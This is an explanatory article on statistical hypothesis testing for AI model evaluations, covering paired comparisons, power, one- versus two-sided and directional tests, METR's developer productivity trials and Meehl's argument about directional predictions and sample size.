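# One-sided, two-sided and equivalence tests for comparing an AI model with a baseline

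## What a hypothesis test says about two models

A hypothesis test is a statistical procedure for judging whether data are compatible with a stated claim. Evaluators use hypothesis tests to compare an AI model with a baseline, which may be an earlier model, an uncompressed version of the same model, a human group, or people working without the model. A language model's score usually comes from a benchmark, a set of questions with a rule for marking the answers. If a new model scores 74% and its baseline 70%, the new model may be more capable, or these questions may have happened to suit it. The evaluator first assumes the second explanation, then calculates how often such luck would produce a four-point gap.

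Such calculations came late to language-model research, where reports tended to print the highest score in bold without further analysis. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) set out the approach that most later work builds on. He assumes that the questions in a benchmark are a random draw from a much larger, unseen population of similar questions. The benchmark score is then an estimate of the score on that population, and standard formulas give the likely size of its error.

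### A running example

Suppose that the new model and the baseline each answer the same 500 questions once, with these results:

| | Baseline right | Baseline wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **New model right** | 310 | 60 |
| **New model wrong** | 40 | 90 |

Of the 500 questions, the new model gets 370 right (74%) and the baseline gets 350 right (70%). On 100 questions (20%), exactly one model is right. The new model is right on 60 of these and the baseline on 40. Only these 100 questions affect the gap, which is (60 − 40)/500, or 4 percentage points.

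The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value that sampling alone produces. To find it here, give each question +1 if only the new model is right, −1 if only the baseline is right, and 0 otherwise. The average of these numbers is the accuracy difference. Their squares equal 1 on 20% of the questions and 0 on the rest, so their variance is 0.20 minus the square of the average difference. That square is 0.04², or 0.0016, small enough to ignore. The standard error of an average is the square root of the variance divided by the number of observations, which gives

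standard error ≈ √(0.20/n).

This comes to 2 points at n = 500, 1 point at n = 2,000 and 0.2 points at n = 50,000. Halving the error takes four times as many questions. *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) derives the same formula for comparing a compressed model with its original, starting from McNemar's 1947 test.

A disagreement rate of 20% is realistic. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found that the variance of the per-question difference is usually close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy of one of the models. At an accuracy of 72%, that is 0.20. Closely related models disagree less. Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, compared compressed models with their originals on individual tasks. Across 1,707 comparisons, the median disagreement was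 12%, and the middle half fell between 6.4% and 22.5%. Models with similar total scores can still disagree on many questions. In one of Singh's experiments, two compressed versions of the same model scored 0.58 points apart on 1,000 mathematics problems but differed on 17.66% of the answers.

### The null hypothesis, the p-value and the confidence interval

The null hypothesis is the statement that an evaluator tries to reject with a test, and it is kept by default when there is too little data to reject it. The most common null hypothesis is that the two models have exactly the same accuracy on the population of questions. This is called a point null because it specifies a single value for the difference, zero. If it were true, and an evaluator repeated the evaluation many times with fresh sets of 500 questions, the observed differences would form a roughly normal (bell-shaped) curve around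 zero, with a standard error of 2 points. The observed gap of 4 points is two standard errors from zero, and gaps at least that large, in either direction, would occur in about 4.6% of the repetitions.

That percentage is the p-value, which is the probability that, if the null hypothesis were true, the data would be at least as far from it as the data observed. Evaluators conventionally reject the null hypothesis when the p-value is below 5%, a threshold called the significance level. The p-value in the example is just below 5%, so they would reject the null hypothesis.

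The American Statistical Association issued a statement on p-values in 2016 because people often misread them. Retraction Watch's *We're using a common statistical test all wrong* (2016) reproduces the statement's six principles, two of which matter here. A p-value is not the probability that a hypothesis is true, so 4.6% is not the chance that the two models are equally good. A p-value also does not measure the size or importance of an effect. With 50,000 questions, a gap of 0.4 points would have the same p-value as the 4-point gap has with 500.

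A confidence interval gives a range for the size of the difference. The usual 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, here from 0.1 to 7.9 points. The 95% describes the procedure, meaning that over many repetitions, 95% of the intervals it produces will contain the true difference. The interval contains exactly those values of the difference that a two-sided test at the 5% level would not reject. The hypothesised value can be any number, though it is usually zero (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025, *Position*). The systematic review *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* found that readers who see intervals make fewer mistakes than readers who see only a verdict of "significant", though many still overstate how certain it is that the interval contains the true value.

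### Error rates and power

A test can reject a null hypothesis that is true, which is a type I error or false positive, or fail to reject one that is false, which is a type II error. The significance level sets the type I error rate. Power is the probability that a test rejects its null when a stated alternative is true, so it is one minus the type II error rate for that alternative.

Power is always calculated for a particular size of difference. If the new model is truly 4 points better, a test of the zero-difference null with 500 questions has a power of about 52%, so it would miss the difference about half the time. With 2,000 questions, the power is 98%. If the true advantage is 2 points, the power is 17% with 500 questions and 52% with 2,000.

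Planning runs the calculation backwards. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the true difference has to be about 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for the significance level plus 0.84 for the power). In the running example:

| Questions | Standard error | 95% interval around the estimate | Difference detectable with 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 2 points | ± 3.9 points | 5.6 points |
| 2,000 | 1 point | ± 2.0 points | 2.8 points |
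| 50,000 | 0.2 points | ± 0.4 points | 0.6 points |

Miller gives the corresponding formula for the number of questions, n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × v/δ², where v is the variance of the per-question difference and δ is the difference to detect. In his example, v is 1/9 and δ is 3 points, so n is 969, and he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions. With the running example's v of 0.20, detecting the same 3-point difference takes about 1,750 questions.

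These error rates hold for one comparison. A technical report that ranks six models involves fifteen pairwise comparisons, each with its own chance of a false positive. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's approach to multiple comparisons.

### Why the comparison is paired

An evaluator who had only the two totals, 74% and 70%, would have to treat them as independent measurements and add their variances. The standard error would then be 2.8 points instead of 2, and the p-value would rise from 4.6% to about 16%, so the same answers would no longer count as evidence of a difference.

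Pairing reduces noise in the gap between two models' scores because both models answer the same questions. If each answered its own random set, one set might be harder than the other. In Miller's notation, pairing lowers the variance of the difference by twice the covariance of the two models' question-level scores, divided by n, so it helps as long as the models tend to do well on the same questions. The reduction is larger for compressed models. Kübler and colleagues calculate that at 50% accuracy and 10% disagreement, the independent-samples formula overstates the standard error by a factor of about 2.2. To use pairing, evaluators must keep, and ideally publish, each model's result on every question, since two totals are not enough to calculate the disagreement rate.

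### What the sample size counts

The n in these formulas is a number of independent questions. Many evaluations produce more data points than that, because models can answer the same question repeatedly and their answers vary. The variance of the per-question difference then has two parts, one from the choice of questions and one from the randomness of the answers. With K answers per question from each model, the standard error is

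√((question variance + answer variance/K)/n).

Only the second part shrinks as K grows. Suppose the variance of 0.20 in the running example consists of 0.08 from the questions and 0.12 from the answers. Sampling ten answers to each of the 500 questions reduces the standard error from 2 points to about 1.4. Sampling a thousand answers to each would still leave it just under 1.3, because the models might compare differently on another 500 questions. An analyst who counted the ten answers as separate questions, using n = 5,000, would report a standard error of 0.6 points, less than half the correct 1.4.

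Sampling several answers per question still helps when answers vary a lot. Wang found that on most benchmarks, variation between answers to the same question contributes more to the paired variance than variation between questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by 11 points for significance in an unpaired comparison with one answer per problem. Pairing the results by problem lowers this threshold to 8 points, and also averaging several answers per problem lowers it to between 2 and 4.

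Whether to include the uncertainty from the choice of questions depends on the claim. NIST's *New Report*, the US standards agency's February 2026 summary of its publication NIST AI 800-3, separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on the fixed set of questions, from "generalized accuracy", performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The choice of questions adds no uncertainty to benchmark accuracy, so enough repeats will measure it precisely. Intervals for generalized accuracy are wider because they include that uncertainty. In an analysis of 22 models, NIST notes that some pairs may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. Most claims that one model is more capable than another concern generalized accuracy, as does the rest of the running example.

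Questions can also depend on each other. DROP, a reading test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, and a model that misunderstands a passage is likely to get several of its questions wrong. Miller calculated a standard error of 1.34 points on DROP when he allowed for this clustering, against 0.44 when he ignored it. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, varied the number of templates used to generate mathematics problems. The standard deviation of scores on 100 problems was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template and 9.2 points when they came from only 10 templates. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were equally wide in both cases, and with 10 templates the nominal 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

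A claim that a new training method beats an old one is about all the models each method might produce, so the right unit is the training run. One model from each method is a sample of one, however long the benchmark. Wang compared models that differed only in the random seed used in training and, on one of two benchmarks, found more significant differences than random variation in the questions and answers would explain. A test on thousands of questions can therefore correctly show that two particular models differ even when their training methods do not.

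### Small benchmarks

The formulas above rely on the central limit theorem, which guarantees that averages of many independent observations are nearly normally distributed. Miller considers this sufficient for benchmarks with many questions, but many benchmarks for advanced capabilities have fewer than a hundred because expert-written tasks are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues simulated evaluations of 3 to 100 questions in which they knew the true accuracy, and counted how often the intervals contained it. For a single model at 100 questions, the nominal 95% interval contained it 92.5% of the time, and smaller sets did worse. Intervals for paired comparisons of two models also contained the true value too rarely. If a model gets every question right or every question wrong, the interval has zero width, which wrongly implies that there is no uncertainty. Bootstrapping, which estimates the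 error by resampling the observed results, did not fix the problem. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Bayesian intervals or, for a single model's accuracy, the Wilson interval, an older formula designed for proportions. They decline to name a sample size at which the normal approximation becomes safe.

The result of a paired comparison depends on the questions where the models disagree. If the two models are equally accurate, each disagreement is like a fair coin toss, so an evaluator can calculate the exact p-value from the binomial distribution, as Kübler and colleagues do. For the 60–40 split in the running example, the exact two-sided p-value is 5.7%, just above the significance threshold, whereas the normal approximation put it just below. A result whose significance depends on the method of calculation is weak evidence either way. With 50 questions and ten disagreements, the new model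 would have to win nine of the ten to reach significance, which would put it 16 points ahead in accuracy.

### Four questions and their null hypotheses

So far the null hypothesis has been a difference of exactly zero, which suits only one of the questions an evaluator may have. The table lists four of these, with the result for each at the 5% level, based on the running example's 500 test questions. For illustration, it assumes a predicted gain of 6 points and a margin of 3 points. The margin is the largest difference the evaluator will treat as too small to matter.

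| Question | Null hypothesis | Verdict on a gap of 4 points, standard error 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Is the new model better? | It is no better than the baseline (a directional null) | Rejected: the new model is better |
| Is it different? | The difference is exactly zero (a point null) | Rejected, narrowly: the models differ |
| Does it match a predicted value? | The difference is exactly the predicted 6 points | Not rejected: the prediction survives |
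| Is it close enough? | The difference is at least as large as the 3-point margin, in either direction | Not rejected: closeness is not shown |

The standard procedure for testing whether a model is close enough to a baseline is TOST, short for "two one-sided tests". An evaluator who claims that a model is better, different or close enough has to reject a null hypothesis that denies the claim, and too little data leaves the claim unsupported. But when the claim is that a model matches a prediction, the claim is itself the null hypothesis, so if it is false, a large benchmark is more likely to refute it than a small one. This contrast is central to the psychologist Paul Meehl's 1967 argument about sample size.

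## Choosing between a one-sided and a two-sided test

An evaluator who thinks a new model is better than its baseline can use a one-sided or a two-sided test. In a one-sided test, the evaluator chooses beforehand which direction of difference to test for. Here the null hypothesis is directional: the new model is no better than the baseline. The test can reject this null only if the data favor the new model. A two-sided test uses the point null hypothesis that the difference is zero, and can reject it if the data favor either model.

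### The two cut-offs

Both tests divide the observed difference by its standard error and compare the result with a cut-off. If the two models are equally accurate, chance will produce a gain of more than 1.645 standard errors in 5% of evaluations, so a one-sided test at the 5% level rejects the null hypothesis above 1.645. A two-sided test splits the same 5% into 2.5% for apparent gains and 2.5% for apparent losses, so it rejects above 1.96 or below −1.96.

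The null hypothesis of a one-sided test is that the new model is no better than the baseline, which includes the possibility that it is worse. The cut-off is set for a difference of exactly zero because that is the case within the null where a false positive is most likely. If the new model were truly 2 points worse, it would pass a one-sided test on 2,000 questions only about once in 7,500 evaluations.

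A gain between the two cut-offs is significant in a one-sided test but not in a two-sided test. Suppose that the new model in the running example is ahead by 1.8 points on 2,000 questions, with a standard error of 1 point. The one-sided p-value is 0.036, and the two-sided p-value is double that, 0.072, because the normal curve is symmetric. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.2 to 3.8 points, includes zero. The 90% interval, from 0.2 to 3.4 points, excludes zero, and its lower end corresponds to a one-sided test at the 5% level. A technical report can therefore correctly include both a significant one-sided result and a 95% interval that contains zero.

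The lower cut-off also reduces the number of questions needed. A one-sided test has 80% power when the true difference is 2.49 standard errors (1.645 + 0.84), compared with 2.8 for a two-sided test. The required number of questions grows with the square of this figure, so the one-sided test needs about 21% fewer. In the running example, it needs about 1,375 questions instead of 1,750 to detect a 3-point gain.

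All of this saving comes from accepting weaker evidence of a gain. A one-sided test at the 2.5% level has the same cut-off as a two-sided test at the 5% level, 1.96, so it needs just as many questions to detect a gain. "Significant at the 5% level" is therefore ambiguous unless the evaluator says which test was used. Pillemer (1991), in *One- versus two-tailed hypothesis tests in contemporary educational research*, noted that articles in educational and psychological journals rarely reported this, even though the choice could change the outcome. Readers who have the estimate and its standard error can divide the estimate by the standard error and apply whichever cut-off they prefer.

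### The case for testing one side

Most claims about a new model are directional. Rubin (2022), in *That's Not a Two-Sided Test! It's Two One-Sided Tests!*, argues that the p-value should match the claim. A two-sided p-value suits the claim that the models differ, and a one-sided p-value suits the claim that the new model is better. The one-sided value is half as large when the data favour the new model, so an evaluator who uses the two-sided value for a directional claim understates the evidence. If the models are equally accurate, a two-sided test at the 5% level will wrongly declare the new one better only 2.5% of the time, which is stricter than the 5% the evaluator announced. The two-sided test also misses more real improvements. With 500 questions and a true gain of 4 points, it has a power of 52%, compared with 64% for the one-sided test.

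A one-sided test also suits decisions that depend on a difference in only one direction. A company that will switch models only if the new one is better will keep its current model whether the new one is equal or worse, so it doesn't need to tell those two cases apart. A safety evaluator may likewise care only whether access to a model improves people's performance at a dangerous task, and a 2026 trial of AI assistance in biology used a one-sided test.

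### The case against

The 5% error rate holds only if the evaluator chose the side before seeing the data. Suppose the evaluator looks at the scores first, then tests for a gain if the new model is ahead and for a loss if it is behind. Any difference of more than 1.645 standard errors in either direction then counts as significant. If the models are equally accurate, this happens in 10% of evaluations, twice the stated rate. An evaluator who planned a two-sided test, obtained 0.072 and then reported 0.036 has done the same thing, and readers cannot tell from the published p-value. Registering the protocol in advance would prevent this. Using a one-sided level of 2.5% would limit false claims to 5% even if the evaluator picked the side afterwards.

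A one-sided test also cannot detect an effect in the other direction, however large. If the new model scored 5 points lower on 2,000 questions, a one-sided test for a gain would give a p-value of almost 1. The evaluator could conclude only that the test had not shown the new model to be better, the same conclusion as if the scores had been equal.

One defence of one-sided tests is that a result in the other direction would sometimes make no sense. Teaching notes from East Carolina University give the example of a 1983 experiment in which mothers smelled two garments and tried to pick the one worn by their own newborn. Sixteen of twenty chose correctly, for a one-sided p-value of 0.006. But four correct choices would have been just as unlikely under guessing, and the researchers would have wanted to know why. A model's score far below chance on a multiple-choice benchmark would also need explaining,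 perhaps by an error in the answer key.

The evaluator can also divide the 5% unequally between the two directions. In *TL;DR*, Lakens (2016) discusses a proposal by Rice and Gaines to allow 4% for the direction that matters more and 1% for the other. If gains matter more, the cut-offs are about 1.75 standard errors for a gain and 2.33 for a loss. This test needs about 14% fewer questions than an equal split to detect a gain with 80% power, which is most of the saving from a one-sided test, and it can still detect a loss. The evaluator must fix the split in advance.

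### Kaiser's three conclusions

Taken literally, a two-sided test supports only the conclusion that the models differ. The psychologist Henry Kaiser objected in 1960 that finding a significant effect without being able to decide its direction "seems a sterile way to do business" (quoted in McDaid, Kutalik and Rousson, 2017, *A five-decision testing procedure to infer on unidimensional parameter*). He proposed a "directional two-sided test" made up of two one-sided tests, one for a gain and one for a loss, each at the 2.5% level. It has the same cut-offs as the ordinary two-sided test but leads to one of three conclusions: the new model is better, it is worse, or the data do not settle the direction.

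With this procedure, an evaluator may declare the new model better when it is worse, an error that the ordinary description of a two-sided test leaves out. East Carolina University's *Controlling Type III Errors* calls this a type III error and credits the concept to Kaiser. Its probability is always below 2.5%, because a model that is worse than the baseline is less likely to appear significantly better than a model that is equal to it would be.

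In 2000, Jones and Tukey proposed a more lenient version. They held that two treatments never have exactly the same effect, so only one of the two directional claims can be false. Each one-sided test can then run at the full 5% level while the overall error rate stays at or below 5%. Rubin reaches the same cut-offs by treating the two directional nulls as separate hypotheses, each with its own error rate. If the models were exactly equal, evaluators using these cut-offs would make a false directional claim 10% of the time. Rubin accepts this because he counts errors per hypothesis, whereas Jones and Tukey rule out exact equality.

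McDaid and colleagues draw a weaker conclusion so that they don't have to assume exact equality is impossible. When the observed gain is between 1.645 and 1.96 standard errors, they conclude only that the new model is at least as good as the baseline. The table shows the results of these procedures for the gain of 1.8 points, with a standard error of 1 point.

| Procedure | "Better" above | "Worse" below | Verdict on the 1.8-point gain | False claims if the models are exactly equal |
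|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided test for a gain | 1.645 | Never | Better | 5% |
| Kaiser's test | 1.96 | −1.96 | Undecided | 5% |
| Unequal split, 4% and 1% | 1.75 | −2.33 | Better | 5% |
| Jones and Tukey's test | 1.645 | −1.645 | Better | 10% |
| McDaid and colleagues' test | 1.96 | −1.96 | At least as good | 5% |

For most model comparisons, Kaiser's version of the two-sided test is the sensible default. Researchers can use it to conclude which model is better, even if that is the baseline, and it does not depend on a choice of side that readers cannot check.

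### Were two-sided tests always directional?

In *Gelman's Type-S Error*, a 2026 post on his blog Replication Index, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack argued that researchers had been using Kaiser's test all along. He was responding to the statistician Andrew Gelman, who had criticised significance testing for assuming a difference of exactly zero. Gelman and his co-authors had proposed that researchers consider type S errors instead, which are confident claims that get the sign of an effect wrong. Schimmack replied that psychologists who reject the hypothesis of zero difference then check which group scored higher and report that direction. In his view, they are running two directional tests at 2.5% each, and the error rates of these tests already include wrong signs.

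A second post, Replication Index's *Losing Sight of the Sign*, suggests why the direction was easy to overlook. Psychologists often reported two-group experiments with the F-test, whose statistic is the square of the t statistic and so is never negative. McNemar's test for paired model comparisons, in its usual form, also squares the difference. For the 60–40 split in the running example, its statistic is (60 − 40)²/100 = 4, and it would also be 4 if the baseline had won 60 to 40.

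In the same post, Schimmack criticises Rubin for holding that a two-sided test cannot show the direction of an effect. Rubin held this view in a 2020 version of his article but later removed it, according to the publisher's correction notice. In the corrected article, he allows the directional claim if the researcher halves the p-value. Their remaining disagreement is about the threshold, since Schimmack would compare the halved value with 2.5% and Rubin with 5%.

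In a short reply that Schimmack posted in the comments, Gelman said that he saw no errors in his work and that the two of them preferred different methods. Lakens (2025) agrees with Schimmack on the main point, arguing that type S errors are conceptually incoherent and that their probabilities are identical to error rates statisticians already use.

Schimmack's arithmetic is right, because rejecting beyond ±1.96 and reading off the sign is the same procedure as Kaiser's. But Gelman's warning still matters for evaluations with low power. If the new model is truly half a point better and the benchmark has 500 questions, a two-sided test will declare it better in 4.4% of evaluations and worse in 1.4%, so about a quarter of the significant results will have the wrong sign. If the true gain is 4 points, the power is 52% and wrong signs almost never occur. Schimmack makes the same observation about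 50% power, and he and Gelman would presumably both tell the evaluator to use more questions.

### METR's trial of experienced developers

A trial of AI coding tools shows what a one-sided test can miss. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) ran the trial for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and reported it in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. Sixteen developers supplied 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, from large open-source projects they had worked on for an average of five years. After each developer listed their tasks, the researchers used a simulated coin toss to assign most of them to be done with or without AI allowed. The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they mainly used Cursor Pro, a code editor with built-in AI, and Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

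Tasks took the developers 19% longer when they were allowed to use AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. Before the trial, the developers had forecast that AI would cut completion times by 24%, while economists had predicted a cut of 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. Even after the trial, the developers believed that AI had made them 20% faster.

Becker and colleagues calculated the interval on a logarithmic scale, as 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate. The interval implies that the estimate is about 2.2 standard errors from zero, which gives a two-sided p-value of about 0.03. Given the forecasts, they could easily have justified a one-sided test for a speed-up. That test would have given a p-value of about 0.99, and they would have concluded only that the trial had not shown a speed-up, which could also have happened in a trial with far too few tasks. Switching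 to a one-sided test for a slowdown after seeing the data would have given a p-value of about 0.014, which overstates the evidence.

Because they reported a two-sided interval, Becker and colleagues could treat the slowdown as a finding and look for its causes. They examined 21 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their own code and the unreliability of the AI's output. The statistical evidence for a slowdown is still fairly limited, because the interval excludes zero by only 2 percentage points and an alternative calculation that resampled developers as well as tasks gave a somewhat wider one. Becker and colleagues also caution against applying the result to other kinds of software work or to later models.

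METR (2026) reported on a second trial, begun in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Among the ten developers who returned from the first trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. Among the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so a two-sided test does not establish the direction of the effect in either group. A one-sided test for a speed-up would not have been significant either. If METR calculated these intervals in the same way as before, the one-sided p-values are about 0.09 and 0.27.

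METR considers these estimates unreliable for a different reason. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks for the same reason. The cut in pay from $150 to $50 an hour probably added to the problem. The trial therefore tended to miss the people and tasks that AI would have helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up is probably larger than estimated.

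Trafimow (2024), in *Distinguishing Between Models and Hypotheses*, uses this kind of problem to argue against directional testing in general. A p-value is calculated from a whole statistical model, which includes assumptions such as random sampling as well as the null hypothesis. A small p-value may mean that one of those assumptions is false, so he concludes that significance tests cannot support any conclusion about direction. That goes too far for a well-run randomized comparison, where an evaluator can check many of the assumptions and judge how much error they could cause. Trafimow himself accepts that small violations are unlikely to explain a very large effect. In METR's second trial, however, the missing tasks could plausibly have shifted the estimates by as much as the effects being measured. METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, and trials in which the researchers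 choose the tasks.

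## Why a one-sided test gets easier to pass as the sample grows

Psychologists often test a theory by predicting a direction from it, such as one group scoring higher than another, and using a one-sided test to reject the directional null hypothesis. According to *The power of directional predictions in psychology* (2023), the vast majority of hypotheses in psychology are directional. Meehl (1967) argued in *Theory-Testing in Psychology and Physics* that collecting more data makes such a test easier to pass, whether or not the theory is any good. He concluded that with a large enough sample, a theory with no merit has about an even chance of passing. Gelman wrote in *OK, I reread that classic paper by Paul Meehl, and* (2026) that he had read the article many times without noticing this point, although Meehl put it in italics in the opening paragraph.

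The argument depends on the difference between a theory and the statistical hypothesis that researchers derive from it. Suppose a developer's theory is that training a language model on chess games improves its mathematical reasoning. The hypothesis is that a new model trained with chess games will answer more mathematics questions correctly than a baseline trained without them. This hypothesis concerns only which model is more accurate, so it can be true even if the theory is false. For example, the new model might be ahead because its training happened to go slightly better.

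### Meehl's two urns

The argument has four steps:

1. A true difference of exactly zero almost never occurs.
2. A theory with no merit predicts the right direction half the time.
3. A large enough sample will detect any difference, however small.
4. With a large enough sample, therefore, a theory with no merit passes the test about half the time.

Meehl based the claim about zero partly on common sense. He asked whether the speed at which schoolchildren name colours could be completely unrelated to their fathers' religion. Religion is related to social class, and social class to vocabulary and the wish to please a teacher, both of which affect a child's speed a little. The children of two denominations would have exactly the same average speed only if all such influences were equal in both groups or cancelled out perfectly.

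Statisticians had noticed the problem before him. The anthology *Everything Is Correlated* quotes Berkson, who wrote in 1938 that a test whose result is known in advance "is no test at all". His example was testing whether data follow a normal curve. No real data follow one exactly, he wrote, so a test on some 200,000 observations will always reject the curve.

A directional null hypothesis does little to avoid this difficulty, even though the data can still turn out the wrong way. To show this, Meehl imagined two urns, one with a counter for every possible theory in some area of psychology and the other with a counter for every possible experiment that compares two groups. A researcher draws one counter from each urn, so the theory has nothing to do with the experiment, and decides at random which group to call the experimental group. The theory "succeeds" if the experimental group truly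 has the higher average. Since the true difference is almost never zero, one group nearly always has the higher average, and half the time it is the one randomly labelled experimental.

In small experiments, sampling error causes researchers to miss many true differences in the predicted direction, so fewer theories pass. As the sample grows, the standard error shrinks, and any fixed difference in that direction eventually exceeds the cut-off of 1.645 standard errors. The proportion of worthless theories that pass therefore rises towards one half.

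Meehl called this model "preposterous" and used it only to find a lower limit. He thought real theories, even those of his uneducated grandmother, have some truth in them, so they should predict the direction correctly more than half the time. He compared a correct prediction of direction to forecasting rain on 17 April in a place where it rains on half of April's days. He held that more data make the test harder to pass in physics, where theories usually predict an exact value.

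### The chance of passing in the running example

Suppose the chess theory is false, and models trained with chess games differ from their baselines only for incidental reasons. For illustration, assume the true differences in accuracy are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1 point, so about two-thirds of them are within 1 point of zero. The observed difference is the true difference plus independent sampling error, so the variances add, and the observed differences have a standard deviation of √(1 + SE²), where SE is the standard error in points.

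The new model passes the one-sided test if the observed difference is greater than 1.645 × SE. Dividing this cut-off by the standard deviation of the observed differences gives the probability of passing:

Φ(−1.645/√(1 + 1/SE²)),

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard normal curve that lies below x. With 500 questions, the standard error is 2 points and the probability is Φ(−1.47), or 7%. With 2,000 questions it is 12%, with 50,000 it is 37%, and with a million it is 47%. On a very small benchmark, where sampling error swamps the true differences, the probability is close to 5%.

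How strongly a pass supports the theory depends on the probability of passing if the theory is true divided by the probability of passing if it is false. With unlimited data, a true theory that predicts a gain is certain to pass and a false one passes half the time, so the ratio is 2. A reader who gave the chess theory a 20% chance of being true would raise that to 33% after a pass.

The table shows the ratio for two versions of the theory. The first implies only that there will be a gain, whose size follows the positive half of the same normal curve. The second implies a gain of 4 points.

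| Questions | False theory passes | True theory of a gain passes | Ratio | True theory of a 4-point gain passes | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 7% | 12% | 1.7 | 64% | 9.0 |
| 2,000 | 12% | 23% | 1.9 | 99% | 8.1 |
| 50,000 | 37% | 74% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.7 |
| Unlimited | 50% | 100% | 2.0 | 100% | 2.0 |

Meehl wrote that a success becomes weaker evidence for the theory as precision increases. In this example, that is true only of the theory that implies a 4-point gain. On a small benchmark, that theory, if true, is far more likely to pass than a false one, but on a huge benchmark a false theory can pass because of a tiny difference. For the theory that implies only a gain, the evidence gets slightly stronger with more questions, but a true theory is never more than twice as likely to pass as a false one.

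These ratios apply when the reader knows only that the new model passed. A large benchmark is much more informative if the report also gives the estimate. If incidental differences are usually about 1 point, an observed gain of 4 points with a standard error of 0.2 would be very surprising, so it would count heavily against the false theory.

### What the 5% error rate covers

Herbert Keuth objected in 1973 that a test at the 5% level cannot have a 50% chance of accepting a false hypothesis. Two years later, Swoyer and Monson replied in *Theory Confirmation in Psychology* that he had confused the hypothesis with the theory. The 5% level limits the chance of accepting the statistical hypothesis that the new model is more accurate when that hypothesis is false. Meehl's 50% is the chance of accepting it when the theory behind it is false, and in most of those cases the hypothesis itself is true.

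In the running example, 2.5% of new models that are truly no better than their baselines pass the test with 500 questions, 1.5% with 2,000 and 0.3% with 50,000. These rates are below 5% because most of these models are worse than their baselines rather than equal to them, and they fall as larger samples make the direction of the difference clearer. Over the same range, the chance that the false chess theory passes rises from 7% to 37%. The test is getting better at identifying the more accurate model, which is what it was designed to do.

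Whether Meehl's argument matters depends on what the evaluator wants to claim. Meehl (1990), in *Why Summaries of Research on Psychological Theories Are Often Uninterpretable*, said that most of his criticism did not apply to "purely technological generalizations", such as whether a sign on an inkblot test predicts suicide risk. The claim that a new model is more accurate than the old one on a given kind of question is of the same type. The evaluator has no theory to confirm, and a significant result supports the claim directly. Meehl's argument does apply if the evaluator also claims that a training method caused the gain, or that the model now reasons better.

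### The evidence from surveys

In the 1967 article, Meehl reported early results from an analysis with his colleague David Lykken. They used questionnaires from more than 55,000 high-school seniors in Minnesota to compare 45 miscellaneous variables, including sex, birth order, religion, college choice, dancing and interest in woodworking. Of the possible pairs, 91% had a statistically significant association. Most of the exceptions involved a few variables that were unreliable or had arbitrary categories.

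In 1990 Meehl gave slightly different figures, reporting significant associations in 92% of 990 pairs of variables among 57,000 students. If none of the variables were related, about 50 pairs would be significant at the 5% level, but he and Lykken found about 910. The typical variable was significantly associated with 41 of the other 44. Some of the associations were hard to explain. For example, 67% of the students who belonged to one Lutheran synod sang or played an instrument, compared with 58% in another.

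He found the same pattern in the Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI), a personality test with 550 statements that people mark as true or false. In data from the Mayo Clinic on about 25,000 men and 25,000 women, the sexes differed significantly on 507 of the statements, including "I like poetry" and "My hands and feet are usually warm enough".

Meehl called this background of real but uninteresting associations the "crud factor", and argued that it is large enough to mislead researchers even in studies of ordinary size. He noted that the MMPI's clinical scales typically correlate at 0.35 to 0.40, then worked out what a more cautious figure of 0.30 would do in an ordinary study. If a researcher splits people into a high and a low half on one variable, the halves will differ by about half a standard deviation on the other. With 37 people in each half, the typical size he found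 in journals, the study has a 64% chance of detecting the difference. A theory whose predicted direction is chosen at random therefore passes about one time in three, or 43% of the time if the correlation is 0.40.

The student data show only that differences of zero are rare, because the tests looked for associations in either direction. Waller tested the directional claim in *The fallacy of the null hypothesis in soft psychology* (2004), using the form in which Meehl had restated it in *Theoretical Risks and Tabular Asterisks* (1978). He used answers to a revised version of the MMPI from more than 80,000 people and chose the direction of each prediction at random. Close to half passed, as the urn model implies.

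The 50% limit also assumes that researchers complete and report every test. Meehl observed in 1990 that psychologists often run a small pilot study first and drop the project if the result points the wrong way. Suppose the developer in the running example tries the chess method on 500 questions and continues to the full 50,000 only if the new model is ahead. If the false theory reaches the full test, its chance of passing is about 51%, up from 37% without the pilot. If pilots always showed the true direction and full-scale tests had perfect power, every false theory that reached a full-scale test would pass it.

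### Randomized experiments

All of this evidence comes from surveys, in which researchers don't assign people to groups. In a randomized experiment, the groups differ systematically only in the treatment, so correlated traits such as social class, religion and vocabulary cannot create a difference between them on average. If the treatment has no effect, the null hypothesis of zero is exactly true and a one-sided test passes 5% of the time, however large the sample.

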